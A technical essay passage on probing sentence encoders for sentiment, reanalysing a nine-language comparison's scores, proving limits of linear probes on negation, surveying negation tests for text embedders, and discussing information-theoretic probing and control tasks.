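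Of the four unsupervised encoders, summed skip-gram is best in six languages, PV-DBOW in Arabic, and the SDAE in Chinese and Russian. Summed skip-gram also beats the bi-LSTM in Italian and Turkish. Ponti and colleagues conclude that no encoder is best everywhere and that simple ones are sometimes preferable.

They add that this partly contrasts with what Hill and colleagues concluded a year earlier. For English there is little contrast, because the only trained encoders that beat summed skip-gram on film reviews in the earlier comparison were skip-thought and an SDAE with pre-trained word vectors, and the nine-language study includes neither.

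### What FastSent's scores show

Among the four unsupervised encoders, which exclude the bi-LSTM, FastSent is second in the six languages where skip-gram comes first, third in Arabic and Russian, and last in Chinese. Ponti and colleagues' statement that FastSent is always the second-best method is therefore true in only six of the nine languages, and only if the bi-LSTM is left out.

The paper infers from FastSent's ranking that a sentence's surroundings also encode its sentiment, because FastSent is the only encoder that learns from neighbouring sentences. The most useful comparison is with summed skip-gram, which also adds word vectors, has 300 coordinates and learns from the same Wikipedia text. FastSent scores lower than skip-gram in eight of the nine languages, and 3.7 points lower on average. The settings differ slightly, since only skip-gram drops very common words during training,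 but there is no sign that an encoder learns more about polarity from neighbouring sentences than from nearby words.

Learning from neighbouring sentences alone may still give word vectors some information about polarity. Testing this would require a baseline that sums random word vectors.

Ponti and colleagues also report that encoders sensitive to the same features behave similarly, and they give the SDAE and the bi-LSTM as their example. Across the nine languages, the scores of these two have a correlation of 0.69. Summed skip-gram and FastSent have a higher correlation, 0.95, although they class FastSent as sensitive to sentence order and skip-gram as sensitive to neither sentence order nor word order. In these results, how an encoder combines words is evidently a better predictor of its scores than its training objective.

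### Two probes that probably learned nothing

PV-DBOW has a deviation of 0.00 in both Dutch and Turkish, which suggests that its probe always gives the same answer. The constant-answer formula from the section on scores, $2p^2/(1+p)$, can be used to check this for Turkish. A score of 58.74 requires the more common class to make up 70.83% of the test set, which matches 85 sentences out of 120.

| Language | Reported score | Nearest constant-answer scores at the listed test size | Exact match |
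|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 56.04 | 55.91 and 56.10 (683 sentences) | 469 of 682 |
| Turkish | 58.74 | 57.97 and 59.06 (121 sentences) | 85 of 120 |

Both matches need one sentence fewer than Ponti and colleagues list. Their Chinese figures suggest why. They list 2,593 training and 1,011 test sentences, and the shared task's Chinese data have 2,592 and 1,010 opinion labels. If they counted a header line in each file as a sentence, all four numbers fall into place. (The Chinese figures also suggest that they used one example per opinion there, instead of merging the opinions in each sentence as they describe, unless every sentence had only one.)

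If neither score came from a constant answer, the chance of both matching to two decimals at one sentence below the listed size would be about 1 in 2,000. That the scores came from constant answers is still an inference, because Ponti and colleagues say their classes are unbalanced but don't give the shares. Counting the labels in the two test sets would settle the question.

If the inference is right, the probe failed to train in these two cases, and the scores don't measure how much polarity PV-DBOW's vectors contain. They also provide a floor for the other encoders. In Turkish, the SDAE is only 4.4 points above the floor and FastSent 6.5, while summed skip-gram is 14.5 above it. Some restarts may have failed in other languages too. In French, PV-DBOW and the SDAE have deviations of more than 8 points, as expected if some restarts learned the task and others gave the same answer every time.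 If so, the average scores don't represent either the successful or the failed restarts.

### Arabic and Chinese

The strangest result is in Arabic, where PV-DBOW scores 76.8, compared with 51.8 for summed skip-gram and 53.9 for FastSent. All three learned from the same text and ignore word order within a sentence, and PV-DBOW's vectors are close to a sum of word vectors. A gap of more than 20 points is therefore hard to explain by what the vectors contain.

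Results from the shared task show that the skip-gram probe did badly in Arabic. Pontiki and colleagues trained a linear classifier on word counts and the category of each opinion, such as service or price. It labelled 76.4% of Arabic opinions correctly as positive, negative or neutral. The words may reveal a good deal about polarity, in which case the skip-gram probe missed it, or most opinions may simply belong to one class. But if the more common class made up 76.4% of the test set, always choosing that class would score 66.2, which is 14 points above the probe.

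In Chinese, the same classifier got 72.2% right across phones and cameras combined. Always choosing a class that makes up 72.2% of the examples would score 60.5, and only the SDAE scores higher. These comparisons are rough because the classifier labelled single opinions, while the probes labelled whole sentences, with neutral ones excluded.

One plausible cause is the scale of the vectors. Ponti and colleagues added word vectors instead of averaging them, and they don't mention standardising the result when they describe the probe. With their initial weights, a 300-dimensional vector of length 30 gives a typical hidden unit an input with a magnitude of about 2.2. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent there is only about 4% of its maximum, so training barely changes the unit's weights. Long sentences produce long vectors, and the Arabic sentences are probably long, since they contain an average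 of 2.2 labelled opinions, compared with 1.3 in the English restaurant reviews. The SDAE doesn't have this problem because its coordinates always lie between −1 and 1, and it did much better than both sums in Arabic and Chinese.

We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened. Anyone who retrained the encoders could find out by dividing the sums by ten and rerunning the probe. Until someone does, the Arabic and Chinese rows are poor evidence that different languages need different encoders. Without them, the remaining evidence is the Russian row, where the SDAE leads summed skip-gram by 3.4 points. Some of that lead may come from the SDAE having 2,400 coordinates to skip-gram's 300.

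### How much could be luck

The deviations in the table cover only restarts of the probe. Ponti and colleagues appear to have trained each encoder once per language, and they don't give the number of restarts, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the averages are. The table gives no deviations for the bi-LSTM. The median of the 36 deviations for the other models is 2.3 points, compared with at most 0.6 in Wieting and Kiela's tests of random encoders with logistic regression.

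The choice of test sentences adds more uncertainty, especially in Turkish, which has only 121. Treating weighted F1 as accuracy, a score of 73 on that set has a standard error of about 4 points. Skip-gram leads the bi-LSTM there by 4.7 points, or roughly six sentences. By McNemar's test, a lead of six is significant only if the two models disagree on fewer than ten sentences, which is unlikely for models this different.

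In Italian, skip-gram leads the bi-LSTM by 1.75 points, or nine sentences out of 512. Its standard deviation across restarts is three times that lead. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, more than a third of restarts would score below the bi-LSTM. FastSent also beats the bi-LSTM in Italian, by less than a point, although Ponti and colleagues mention only skip-gram.

So neither win over the bi-LSTM, the supposed upper limit, is secure. In Turkish the bi-LSTM set a weak limit anyway, because it had to learn its recurrent weights from about a thousand sentences. The best system that Pontiki and colleagues list for the Turkish restaurant reviews labelled 84.3% of opinions correctly, with neutral as a third option and with the help of outside data.

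Skip-gram's leads over the other unsupervised encoders are clearer in some languages than in others. In French it is 8.5 points ahead of FastSent, with small deviations for both. If the two probes disagree on 30% of the 534 sentences, the standard error of that gap is about 2.4 points, so the lead is clear on these vectors. In Italian and English the leads are 1.0 and 2.7 points, both smaller than skip-gram's own deviation. The other three leads are in between. Skip-gram's lead in six of the nine languages is still decent evidence that summed skip-gram is a strong baseline, and it agrees with the English results in earlier sections.

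### Does the type of negation explain the differences?

Ponti and colleagues suggest that scores depend on how a language expresses negation. They took their categories from the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammatical features. Miestamo's *Symmetric and Asymmetric Standard Negation* defines the main one. Negation is symmetric if the negative sentence differs from the affirmative only by its negative marker, and asymmetric if something else changes too. English has both kinds. "She is singing" becomes "She is not singing", but "She sings" becomes "She does not sing".

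Ponti and colleagues observe that the bi-LSTM scores lower in languages with asymmetric negation, which they list as Chinese, English and Turkish. They suggest that the extra changes negation makes to a sentence in these languages create noise. Leaving out Italian, these are the model's three lowest scores, and three languages picked in advance would be the lowest of eight by chance only one time in 56. But French scores only 0.15 points above English, and one French test sentence changes the score by 0.19 points. With Italian included, the three would rank this low by chance one time in twelve. Ponti and colleagues also proposed the explanation after seeing the scores, and they had four atlas features, several types of word structure and several text domains to choose from. With only nine languages, some feature was likely to fit.

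The classification is also less clear-cut than they suggest. Miestamo's atlas entries, *Datapoint Turkish*, *Datapoint Mandarin* and *Datapoint English*, all give the value "Both", and he warns that the map doesn't show how common each type is within a language. The asymmetric type is the exception in Turkish, according to Linglib's *Turkish Negation Fragment*, part of an online library of formalised grammar. Progressive, past, future and evidential verbs take a negative suffix, so *geldi* ("came") becomes *gelmedi* ("didn't come"), and only the aorist, a general present tense, changes in another way. Restaurant reviews mostly describe past visits, so most of their negations are probably symmetric. Standard Arabic often changes the verb form when it negates the past, as when *kataba* ("he wrote") becomes *lam yaktub* ("he did not write"), yet the bi-LSTM scored highest on Arabic.

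Spanish and Italian are useful to compare because both normally put one negative word before the verb. The bi-LSTM scored 85.1 in Spanish and 65.9 in Italian. Ponti and colleagues reasonably suspect that the Italian dataset, which consists of tweets, caused the gap. If so, changing the dataset may shift the score by 19 points, more than the range across the other eight languages. The datasets also differ in several of those languages.

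A simpler explanation for Turkish, which Ponti and colleagues also raise, is its large number of word forms. Çetin and Eryiğit (2018), who studied the same Turkish reviews in *Türkçe Hedef Tabanlı Duygu Analizi İçin Alt Görevlerin İncelenmesi*, describe how suffixes multiply these forms. The single word *getiremez*, for example, means "he or she cannot bring". Many forms in the test sentences never occur in the training sentences, and reviewers often add to the problem by typing plain Latin letters in place of Turkish ones. Turkish also has the smallest training set of the nine languages, so rare forms are a particular problem for a network that learns from labels. For a sum of word vectors, a negative suffix could even be an advantage. If *gelmedi* is common enough on Wikipedia to have its own vector, a probe can score it differently from *geldi*.

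Ponti and colleagues offer another explanation for the scores of summed skip-gram, which they say tend to fall when negation is too common, as in Arabic and Russian, or too rare, as in Chinese. A rule that allows low scores at both extremes is easy to fit to nine languages, and they show counts of negative markers for only eight, leaving out Turkish. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Arabic results, where skip-gram is 35 points behind the bi-LSTM. For misread negations to account for that gap, roughly a third of the test sentences would have to contain a negation that the probe got wrong and the bi-LSTM got right, but the paper notes that negative markers occur in a limited number of examples.

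Finally, they examined which words influence the bi-LSTM. They gave it translations of "I like everything in this restaurant" and "I don't like anything in this restaurant", and calculated the derivative of the class score with respect to each word's vector, which measures how much a small change in the vector would change the score. In Spanish the pronouns *todo* ("everything") and *nada* ("nothing") mattered most, and in Russian only the verb mattered. In Arabic the verb mattered most in the positive sentence and the pronoun in the negative one.

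They connect this to whether a language uses negative pronouns together with "not". They say Arabic always does, Spanish sometimes does and Russian never does. Their own translations suggest that they swapped Arabic and Russian, since the Russian sentence combines "not" with "nothing" and the Arabic one combines "not" with "any thing". Even if they didn't, one pair of sentences per language couldn't establish the connection. The derivatives also describe the supervised network, so they aren't evidence about the four unsupervised encoders.

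### What a repeat would change today

In *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource*, Fehle, Hellwig and colleagues (2026) show how to make languages more comparable. They used the same English, Spanish, French, Dutch and Russian restaurant reviews and added German and Czech reviews with the same categories. They cut every training set to 1,162 examples with a similar mix of topics, ran each configuration with five seeds, and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. They fine-tuned or prompted their models, so their scores don't measure what frozen vectors contain, but a probing study could copy the design.

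Fehle and colleagues left out Turkish. A repeat could include it by pooling the 1,129 Turkish sentences and using cross-validation, which would reduce the standard error from 4 points to about 1.3. The repeat would leave out Arabic, Chinese and Italian unless someone found restaurant reviews in those languages.

A logistic regression on standardised vectors, reported next to a constant-answer baseline and TF-IDF, would bring the biggest improvement for the least effort. It would show whether the Arabic and Chinese scores reflect the encoders or the probe. Skip-gram, PV-DBOW and FastSent also take little enough compute to train five times each, and the SDAE should match them in size.

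The encoders would also change. Šmíd and Král (2025) note in their survey, *Cross-lingual Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, that fastText uses parts of words, which helps with rare and heavily inflected forms. Multilingual language models also split words into pieces. Comparing fastText with ordinary skip-gram in Turkish would test the rare-forms explanation directly. A single multilingual model would give every language the same architecture, though not the same amount of training text. Fehle and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models performed very unevenly across languages despite comparable labelled data.

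Testing the effect of negation types across languages would require dozens of languages and, ideally, the same reviews in each. The reviews could be translated, but Fehle and colleagues warn that translated datasets often lack the quality of hand-labelled ones. Comparing sentences within a language is easier. The English test set has 1,102 sentences, and comparing a probe's accuracy on those with and without a negative marker would reveal more about negation than the nine language averages can.

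## Negation and word order

A probe that labels 80% of review sentences correctly may be using the polarity of the sentences or only the polarity of their words. The two usually agree, so an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show which one the probe uses. They disagree in sentences like "The soup was not good", which provably cause errors for one large family of probes.

### Why no sentiment lexicon can handle "not"

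A linear probe on summed or averaged word vectors amounts to a lexicon with one fixed score per word. Suppose we want it to handle "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". It has to score "good" above "bad", and "not bad" above "not good". With summed vectors, that means

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{good}}+b>\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}}+b$$

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_{\text{not}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}})+b>\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_{\text{not}}+\mathbf{v}_{\text{good}})+b$$

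The first line simplifies to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{good}}>\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}}$. In the second, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{not}}$ and $b$ cancel, leaving $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{bad}}>\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{good}}$, which contradicts the first. Averaging only halves the word terms in the second line, so the contradiction remains.

The proof assumes nothing about the word vectors, so better vectors, more coordinates or more labels can't get around it. It also covers longer sentences, because the words in "The soup was" cancel too. It depends only on the order of the scores, which matters because "not bad" is only mild praise. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, the paper that introduced SST, point out that negating a negative sentence makes it less negative but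 not necessarily positive. A lexicon can't even get the order right, since it always ranks "not good" above "not bad".

It can get at most three of the four right, for instance by giving "not" a strongly negative score and misclassifying "not bad". Iyyer and colleagues saw this pattern in their deep averaging network. It correctly labelled "this movie was good", "this movie was bad" and "this movie was not good", but called "the movie was not bad" negative. The network also treated "not" and "n't" as strongly negative when given either one alone. The proof doesn't apply to this network because it has hidden layers. It could have learned the fourth case, but its training evidently wasn't enough to teach it.

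### What a hidden layer can and can't repair

An MLP probe can label all four phrases correctly, as in the toy case in the first section, because it can learn to reverse its verdict whenever "not" is present. But an average doesn't record which word "not" applies to. Compare these two sentences:

- The film is funny and never dull.
- The film is dull and never funny.

"It was good, not bad at all" and "It was bad, not good at all" contain the same seven words but have opposite polarity. An encoder that ignores word order gives them the same vector, so any probe gets exactly one of them right. On a test set made of such pairs, the probe's accuracy is 50%.

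Encoders that take order into account can escape both limits, but a linear probe benefits only if the encoder has already combined "not" with the word it negates. Let $\mathbf{s}_x$ be the vector of a sentence with the adjective $x$, and $\mathbf{t}_x$ the change in that vector when we insert "not". The probe ranks all four sentences correctly only if

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{t}_{\text{bad}}-\mathbf{t}_{\text{good}})>\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{s}_{\text{good}}-\mathbf{s}_{\text{bad}})>0.$$

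"Not" must therefore shift "bad" further in the positive direction than it shifts "good", and the difference must be larger than the original gap between them. If "not" shifts every sentence by the same amount, the difference is zero and the probe fails, as it does with a sum.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how negation shifts vectors in the text encoders of models that match captions to images. Adding "not" changed the vector by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The paper concludes that the vectors encode negation. That seems right, and a probe could probably use the shared direction to detect "not". But the shared part of the shift moves "good" and "bad" alike, so only the part that differs between words can reverse the predicted sentiment.

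### Why ordinary test sets hide the problem

Few sentences in the usual datasets depend on negation. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, trained a detector for negative words and affixes and found them in 16% of SST-2's examples, compared with 23% to 30% of sentences in general English. The comparison is a little unfair because most of SST-2's examples are short phrases. Of the 872 whole sentences in its validation set, 263 (30%) contain a negation.

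Hossain and colleagues read all 263 sentences with negation and judged that removing it would leave the label unchanged in 63% of them. The negation matters in the other 97 or so, which make up about 11% of the validation set. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2. Its macro-F1 was 0.94 on sentences without negation, 0.93 on those with it, and 0.86 on those where the negation mattered. Because so few sentences are in that last group, the eight-point drop lowers the overall score by only about one point.

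Redundancy also helps, since a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to use several unfavourable words. Conneau and colleagues found the same effect for tense. In 95.2% of their test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so averaged word vectors did well without identifying the main verb. For sentiment, *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) cites earlier work in which the single most important word was enough to predict over 60% of examples correctly.

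Socher and colleagues found that two classifiers with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on negated sentences. One classifier counted words and pairs of words, and the other was a network that combined vectors along the grammatical tree. Both were trained on sentiment labels. On whole sentences, the network was 85.4% accurate and the word-count classifier 83.1%. When the researchers negated 21 positive sentences, the network correctly switched from positive to negative on 15 of them (71.4%) and the word-count classifier on 4 (19.0%).

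### Tests that isolate negation and order

A **contrast set** is a group of examples that differ only slightly, such as a sentence and its negation. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes scoring a model by its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every example right. On pairs with the same words and opposite polarity, a classifier using an encoder that ignores word order has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of 0%. Tossing a coin for each sentence would give a consistency of 25%.

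Another option is to test on natural sentences that contain a negation or a concession. Iyyer and colleagues found 92 SST sentences with both "not" or "n't" and "but". Their network did better on these than on the full dataset, with a five-class accuracy of 53.3%, because it predicted a negative label for 61% of them and nearly half were negative. On the 48 positive sentences, it scored only 37.5%. Results on such a subset should therefore always be split by label.

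Socher and colleagues tested concession separately, using 131 cases of the form "X but Y" in which the two halves differ in sentiment. They counted a case as correct only if the model labelled both halves and their combination correctly. The tree-based network was correct on 41% of cases and the word-count classifier on 27%.

One way to test whether a probe relies on word order is to train it on normal sentences, then shuffle the words of each test sentence before encoding it. Shuffling doesn't change averaged word vectors, so the probe's score stays the same. If another encoder's score barely falls, the probe was relying mostly on individual words. A large fall is harder to interpret, since the encoder may work poorly on text unlike its training data. Conneau and colleagues avoid this problem by using word order as the label. In one task, the classifier has to detect whether two neighbouring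 words have been swapped, and in another, whether a sentence's two clauses have been swapped. Averaged vectors score at chance on both because averaging discards word order. Success on these tasks shows that a vector contains information about order, but not that this information affects its polarity.

The most demanding test is to train an MLP probe on sentences without negation and then test it on negated ones. A probe trained on negated sentences can learn the effect of "not" during training. Without them, it can succeed on "not good" only if the encoder already places that phrase near "bad". *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports an encouraging result from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Clustering the vectors after the first layer gives a direction that separates positive from negative words. The vector of a negated sentiment word flips its position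 along that direction as it passes through later layers.

A model can also misclassify a sentence because of a "not" that doesn't change its sentiment. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* describes adding neutral phrases to simple sentences, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". Sentiment classifiers based on BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT failed on these sentences, although they had handled ordinary negation.

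### A controlled experiment on sentence embeddings

In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) tested whether frozen vectors record what a negation applies to. They generated sentences with two verbs and one negation, such as "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". They then trained an MLP to decide, from the sentence vector and the identity of one verb, whether that verb was negated. They put adverbs before the verbs so that "not" wasn't always next to the verb it negates, and some adverbs appeared only in the test sentences. The task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

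Two further tasks were to determine whether a given noun came before a given verb and whether the noun performed the verb's action. Guessing scores 50% on all three tasks.

| Encoder | Word order | Who did it | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged skip-gram vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-thought, left to right | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
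| InferSent | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The near-chance scores for averaged vectors are a check on the test. An average can't show which verb "not" belongs to, so a high score would have meant that the answer could be predicted from vocabulary alone. The 55.0 for word order reflects a slight bias of this kind.

Three of the sequence encoders did almost perfectly on negation, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders simply link "not" to the next verb. This would explain why skip-thought did worse when half of its vector came from processing the sentence backwards, since the verb then comes before the negation. Another possible reason they mention is that each half had only 1,200 coordinates. The encoders' poor scores on identifying who did what suggest that they weren't tracking grammatical structure more generally.

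This experiment also leaves open how the sentence vector encodes polarity. The vector may encode that "not" applies to "good" and, separately, that "good" is positive. An MLP could combine these two facts, but a linear probe can detect the negated sentiment only if the encoder has already combined them.

### Current text embedders

Recent tests mostly compare vectors by cosine similarity instead of training a probe. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether eight widely used embedders place a sentence closer to a close paraphrase than to a negated copy. On average they did so 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. A harder test, SemAntoNeg, has three candidates that mix negations with antonyms, so an embedder must account for cases where the two cancel out. The same eight embedders averaged 58.6%, where chance is 33.3%. The best of three embedders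 built on language models reached 81.8%.

Cao then gave more weight to the coordinates that helped tell paraphrases from negations. Learning these weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the average by 14.5 points without any change to the embedders. The vectors therefore already contained much of the information, but plain cosine similarity gave it too little weight. Weights learned from simple negations added only 2.4 points on SemAntoNeg, so the useful coordinates seem to depend on the kind of negation.

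Tests like Cao's first one are biased against the embedder because a negated copy repeats nearly every word of the original, while a paraphrase replaces many of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this effect with short instructions and nine embedder configurations. When the reversals shared many words with the original and the paraphrases shared few, most configurations rated every reversal as more similar than every paraphrase. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, the two best configurations told them apart fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. These figures are rough because there were only ten pairs of each kind, but the difference between the two results is too large to ignore.

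*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used a search test called NevIR, which works like a contrast set. Each case has two queries that differ in a negation and two documents, each of which answers one query. An embedder scores only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. MPNet, a popular embedder, did so in 8.1% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. An embedder that ignores the negation ranks the documents the same way both times and scores 0, so MPNet's low result suggests that it mostly ignores negation rather than ranking the documents at random.

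They then had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, and trained MPNet to keep each sentence close to its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. This raised its NevIR score to 40.6% and its average on MTEB's classification tasks from 65.1% to 69.7%, with particularly large gains on sentiment, but lowered its retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8. Better handling of negation may not explain the sentiment gains, because another version of MPNet, trained on different negation data, reached 70.8% on classification with only 18.1% on NevIR.

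Language models show a similar weakness in their answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most models are almost perfect on plain prompts and significantly worse on negated ones. Negating a prompt consistently shifts their probabilities towards the right answer, but the shift is often too small to change which answer comes first. A linear probe fails in the same way when "not" moves the vectors in the right direction but not far enough.

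### A test to run

None of these experiments trains a polarity probe on a current embedder's plain sentences and then tests it on negated ones. That takes an afternoon:

1. Collect 40 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "tasty" and "bland", and choose five subjects that suit each pair.
2. For every subject, write four sentences: "The soup was really tasty", "The soup was really bland", "The soup was not tasty" and "The soup was not bland". Using "really" keeps the lengths equal.
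3. Add a pair with the same words: "The soup was tasty, not bland" and "The soup was bland, not tasty".
4. Encode everything with averaged word vectors, a random recurrent network and the encoder under study.
5. Split the data by adjective pair, so that no test adjective occurs in training. Train a linear probe and an MLP probe on the plain sentences alone, then on plain and negated sentences together, and finally with the same-words pairs included.
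6. Report accuracy and contrast consistency. Also count how often "not bland" scores above "not tasty", in case the probe treats "not bland" as faint praise.

For averaged vectors, the arguments above fix the limits in advance:

| Training sentences | Test sentences | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated | Plain and negated | At most 75% | Up to 100% |
| Plain only | Negated | At most 50%, if it gets the plain ones right | No fixed limit, but no reason to succeed |
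| Any | Same-words pairs | Exactly 50% | Exactly 50% |

If a classifier on the averaged word vectors scores above a limit, there is a mistake in the code or the test sentences. If a linear probe on the encoder under study scores above the linear limits, the encoder has combined "not" with the adjective. The random network's score shows how much of this effect arises without training, since that network also gives different vectors to sentences that contain the same words in different orders.

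The classifier tends to get sentences with the same adjectives right or wrong together, so the effective sample size is 40 adjective pairs, not 200 sets. A consistency of 50% therefore has a standard error of about 8 points, and adding adjectives reduces this error more than adding subjects does. Template sentences are simpler than real reviews, so it helps to add natural sentences in which removing the negation would change the label. SST-2's validation set has about 97 of these, which gives an accuracy of 80% a standard error of 4 points.

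## What accuracy shows about the vector

A probe that labels 85% of sentences correctly seems to show that the encoder has captured sentiment. But everything that reveals the polarity of a sentence was already in the sentence, and the encoder only computed something from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this objection into a mathematical argument. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

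$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

If positive and negative sentences are equally common, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ about polarity is 1 bit. The data processing inequality states that no computation on $X$ can increase this information. For a sentence $x$ and its vector, that means

$$I(Y;\mathrm{ENC}(x))\le I(Y;x).$$

A vector contains as much information about polarity as its sentence does if the encoder gives every sentence a different vector, since a large enough table could then turn each vector back into its sentence. Pimentel and colleagues argue that contextual encoders such as BERT practically always do this, ignoring rounding. Almost any recurrent network with random weights does it too. For such encoders, it is true that the vector contains information about polarity before anyone trains a probe. Averaged word vectors are an exception, because sentences with the same words share a vector.

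A probe's score depends on how easily it can extract a property from a vector, which can differ between two vectors with the same information. In experiments from the same paper, Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in eleven languages, from BERT's vectors and from fastText's context-free word vectors. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information, yet in six languages the probes extracted less from them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data.

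### Information for a given reader

Call any procedure that extracts polarity from a vector a reader, whether it is cosine similarity or a deep network. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf s\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f(Y\mid\mathbf s)\big]$$

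The last term is the average log loss of the best reader in the class, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the loss of the best reader that ignores the vector. If the class includes every possible function, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If the class includes only linear probes, the difference measures how much information about $Y$ a linear probe can extract from the vector.

Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. The toy vectors from the first section are another example. With the coordinates $x_1$ (praise or blame) and $x_2$ (negated or not), the best logistic regression on "good", "not bad", "not good" and "bad" gives each phrase a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. Adding the coordinate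 $x_1x_2$ raises it to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. An encoder can likewise make a sentence's sentiment easier for a classifier to use, though it can't add sentiment that the sentence lacks.

Accuracy also gives a minimum for the total information. With two equally common classes and accuracy $a$, the vector must contain at least

$$1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

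bits about polarity, which is 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.57 at 91.3%. A low accuracy gives no maximum, because another probe might do better.

### Control tasks

A high score can also come from a probe that is good at learning arbitrary rules. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this ability in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

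| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so it mostly used its extra capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, a popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

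This design doesn't work for whole sentences. A probe can predict a word's random tag in the test set only if it has seen that word in training, and review sentences hardly ever repeat. If every sentence gets its own random label, all probes score about 50% on new sentences, so selectivity is just accuracy minus about 50 points.

One way to address this is to measure memorization on the training sentences. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) shuffle the labels and record how many a probe can fit. For a linear probe on sentence vectors, though, the result would mostly reflect the number of coordinates, which limits how many arbitrary labels the probe can fit.

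Because words recur across sentences, a random lexicon would preserve more of Hewitt and Liang's idea. Each word gets a random score, and the sign of the summed scores in a sentence determines its label. The labels then follow a consistent rule unrelated to meaning. A linear probe on 300-dimensional averages can't set each word's score separately. If it does much better on real polarity than on the random lexicon, the word vectors must group words in a way that suits sentiment.

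Random labels can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in one of a model's internal states will succeed. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. For reviews, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among sentences about the same product. A probe that had only learned which products people dislike would score just as well on the shuffled labels.

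Selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. If a word is easy to identify from its vector, its random tag is also easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made the probe look unselective although another test had suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still recommends selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. High selectivity shows that the vectors suit the real labels better than arbitrary ones. Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because it can come from either an oversized probe or vectors that clearly identify each word.

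### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues see no reason to restrain probes at all. The log loss of any probe, measured over new sentences, gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(Y;\mathbf s)\ge H(Y)-\text{average log loss}$$

If a small probe extracts 0.5 bits per sentence and a larger one extracts 0.7, the small probe missed some of the information in the vector. The best probe therefore gives the tightest lower bound on that information. By this reasoning, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes it. It also gives no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, since memory is part of knowing a language.

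This argument implies that the encoder is irrelevant. A perfect probe would extract everything from every lossless encoder, trained or random, so all of them would score the same. The paper accepts this and concludes that perfect probes would teach us about language, not about the vectors. It recommends that researchers study how easily a property can be extracted, but leaves open how to define ease of extraction.

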